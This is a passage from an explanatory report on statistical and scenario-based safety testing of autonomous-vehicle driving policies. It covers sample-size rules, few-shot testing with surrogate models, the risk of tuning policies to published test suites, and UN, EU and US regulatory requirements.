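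The other rule limits two mistakes, rejecting a policy that is comfortably good enough and accepting one that is not. Let p₀ be the highest permitted failure rate and p the rate the developer expects, which Wiesbrock takes to be about half of p₀. Then

n ≥ [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)².

With a 5% chance of each mistake, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645. For limits of p₀ = 1% and p = 0.5%, the rule requires about 3,130 runs, and the policy passes if no more than about 22 fail. For a permitted rate of one in 10,000, the rule requires about 315,000 runs.

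Three hundred runs without a failure would also show that the failure rate is below 1%, with a tenth of the effort. However, a policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. The larger test gives an adequate policy a fair chance of passing.

The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because someone who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look good will accept bad policies more than 5% of the time. If the requirement has to hold separately for day and night, each needs its own 3,130 runs, drawn from the conditions at that time.

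### A budget of ten runs

Even 300 runs may be too many on a test track. Li, He and colleagues tried to estimate crash rates from 5, 10 or 20 runs in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024). In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the tested car. The two variables are the distance between the cars and how fast that distance is changing. Recordings of human driving show how common each combination is.

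The method relies on surrogate models, which are simulated drivers that the tester expects to resemble the car under test. For every combination, it is already known whether each surrogate crashes. A program chooses a fixed set of scenarios, and a neural network learns how similar each one is to all the others. The result of each test counts for the scenarios similar to the one tested, weighted by how common they are. The program adjusts the network and the chosen scenarios to minimize the largest error across the surrogates. Most of the chosen tests lie near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the surrogates differ.

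The average errors for three test cars, as percentages of their true crash rates, were:

| True crash rate per cut-in | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297% | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.142% | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.066% | 35% | 31% | 23% |

Estimates from random draws of ordinary driving had errors of nearly 200%. Ten such draws would contain no crash 97% of the time, even for the worst of the three cars.

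This is a remarkable result for so few runs, but most of the information comes from the surrogates. All four surrogates and all three test cars were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, so the cars resembled the models used to choose the tests. The method guarantees a maximum error only if the tested car's crash probabilities are a weighted average of the surrogates'. A learned policy might crash in a cut-in that every surrogate handles easily, and the ten tests would probably miss that weakness. If one test did hit it, the method would apply the failure to a large region of ordinary, safe cut-ins and greatly overestimate the crash rate.

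### Four claims from one result

A developer might use a 95% pass rate to argue that the policy passes these scenarios, that it would prevent a certain share of the crashes human drivers now have, that it crashes less often per mile than people do, or that it has no serious failures outside the tests. These claims need very different amounts of further evidence.

The test results directly support the claim that one version of the policy passes 95% of these scenarios in this simulator. To extend that claim to the real car, the tester needs to repeat some of the scenarios on a track and compare the outcomes with those in the simulator.

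A claim about preventing crashes also depends on whether the suite has the right share of each crash type, realistic details and realistic reactions from other drivers, and on how many crashes the suite represents. The two-vehicle intersection crashes that Song and colleagues selected account for about 30% of the crashes in the national files. If a tenth of all cars ran the policy, spread evenly through traffic, 19% of two-vehicle crashes would involve at least one of them. If the policy prevented 95% of the selected crashes that involved these cars, it would remove 0.95 × 0.19 × 0.30, or about 5%, of police-reported crashes, before subtracting any new crashes it caused.

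To compare crashes per mile, the developer also needs exposure data and tests of encounters that people handle safely. Once a fleet has driven enough miles, a direct comparison such as the one by Teoh and colleagues is more convincing.

No finite test suite can show that a policy has no serious failures in untested scenarios. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation and similar methods suit known triggering conditions better than unknown ones, and some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. A developer can also search for failures, limit where the cars operate at first, and monitor them on the road.

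Recordings from a fleet can show how often unfamiliar situations turn up. If a million recorded encounters include 50 kinds of situation that occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 50 in a million. This estimate doesn't show how the policy would perform in a new situation, and it depends on how finely situations are classified. For example, a car whose paint blends into the road won't count as a new kind of situation if nobody records paint.

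### Tuning to a published suite

Developers who know the exact scenarios can raise the pass rate without making the policy safer to the same degree. They can do this just by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 5%, but fail in different scenarios. On a suite of 200 runs, each version fails ten on average, while the best of the 20 typically fails about five. A developer who releases that version and reports its score will understate its failure rate by about half.

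Training on the suite can do more damage. A learned policy might come to brake for the particular junction, car model and timing in a published k3 test, and still hit a different car emerging from a different side street. The policy would still pass the published scenarios, but that would no longer be evidence that it passes others like them. An estimate of prevented crashes would then be too high, because it assumes that each test represents thousands of similar crashes. Werling and colleagues also name overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, as a reason for extra care with machine learning.

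With a Bayesian network, the tester can easily prevent some of the tuning of policies to the test scenarios by publishing the distribution and drawing new scenarios for every version, with new junctions and new values for details such as paint and timing. If the policy does much worse on the new scenarios than on the published ones, the developer has tuned it too closely to the published ones.

Testing on new draws from the same distribution can't reveal harm outside that distribution. A policy could learn to brake whenever a car waits at a side street, which would help in k3 tests. On the road, most waiting cars stay where they are, and the unnecessary braking could cause rear-end crashes that the suite doesn't contain.

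### What assessors ask about scenarios

The main international rules call for developers to justify their choice of scenarios rather than reach a fixed pass rate. The UN's draft regulation for approving vehicles with an ADS is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Virtual test tools must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

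Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs about scenarios. Manufacturers must describe how they identify and generate scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures, using data, expert knowledge and random methods. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge whether the simulations, track tests and road tests together are sufficient. The quoted paragraphs count real-world testing as part of the evidence, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it summarizes them as saying that miles driven are "not evidence".

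Proposals for guidance on the regulation would let assessors consider more than the manufacturer's own test suite. Under SAE's *ADS* (2026), an assessor could point out missing scenarios, request more evidence, and ask for changes to starting conditions or surroundings to check that the results are representative. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would allow confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Such variations would also make it harder to pass by tuning a policy to known tests.

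The draft requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and would not presume any single approach to be better. Doing better than the drivers who crashed would be too low a standard, as with the fatal crashes in Chandler.

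The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), contain principles for deriving normal, critical and failure scenarios relevant to the ODD, and for turning logical scenarios into concrete ones. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2025) considers the highway code as well as the ODD when it generates scenarios. For example, a rule about obeying police officers could lead to the closed-road scenario.

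The international standard ISO 34502 gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during development. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard covers only limited-access highways, so it wasn't written for the intersections in the crash network.

Federal oversight in the United States gives much weight to incidents after they happen. In 2026, NHTSA applied to extend its crash reporting requirements for three years in a shorter form. It had also asked for comments on a parallel UN technical regulation, which UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes as combining virtual, track and road tests with a safety case. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked how the draft might affect future American rules. Participating countries still have to decide whether to bring such a regulation into their own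 law.

None of the provisions described here requires a test distribution derived from crash data or accepts one as sufficient on its own. The UN draft requires data-driven methods, and crash records could be one source. For BMW's approved system, Werling and colleagues took the conditions for their example tests from customer cars in ordinary traffic and used accident data to estimate how badly a collision would injure people. A developer could similarly submit tests drawn from the crash network as evidence about critical situations at intersections, with a written justification for the shares. Normal driving and system failures would need separate tests.
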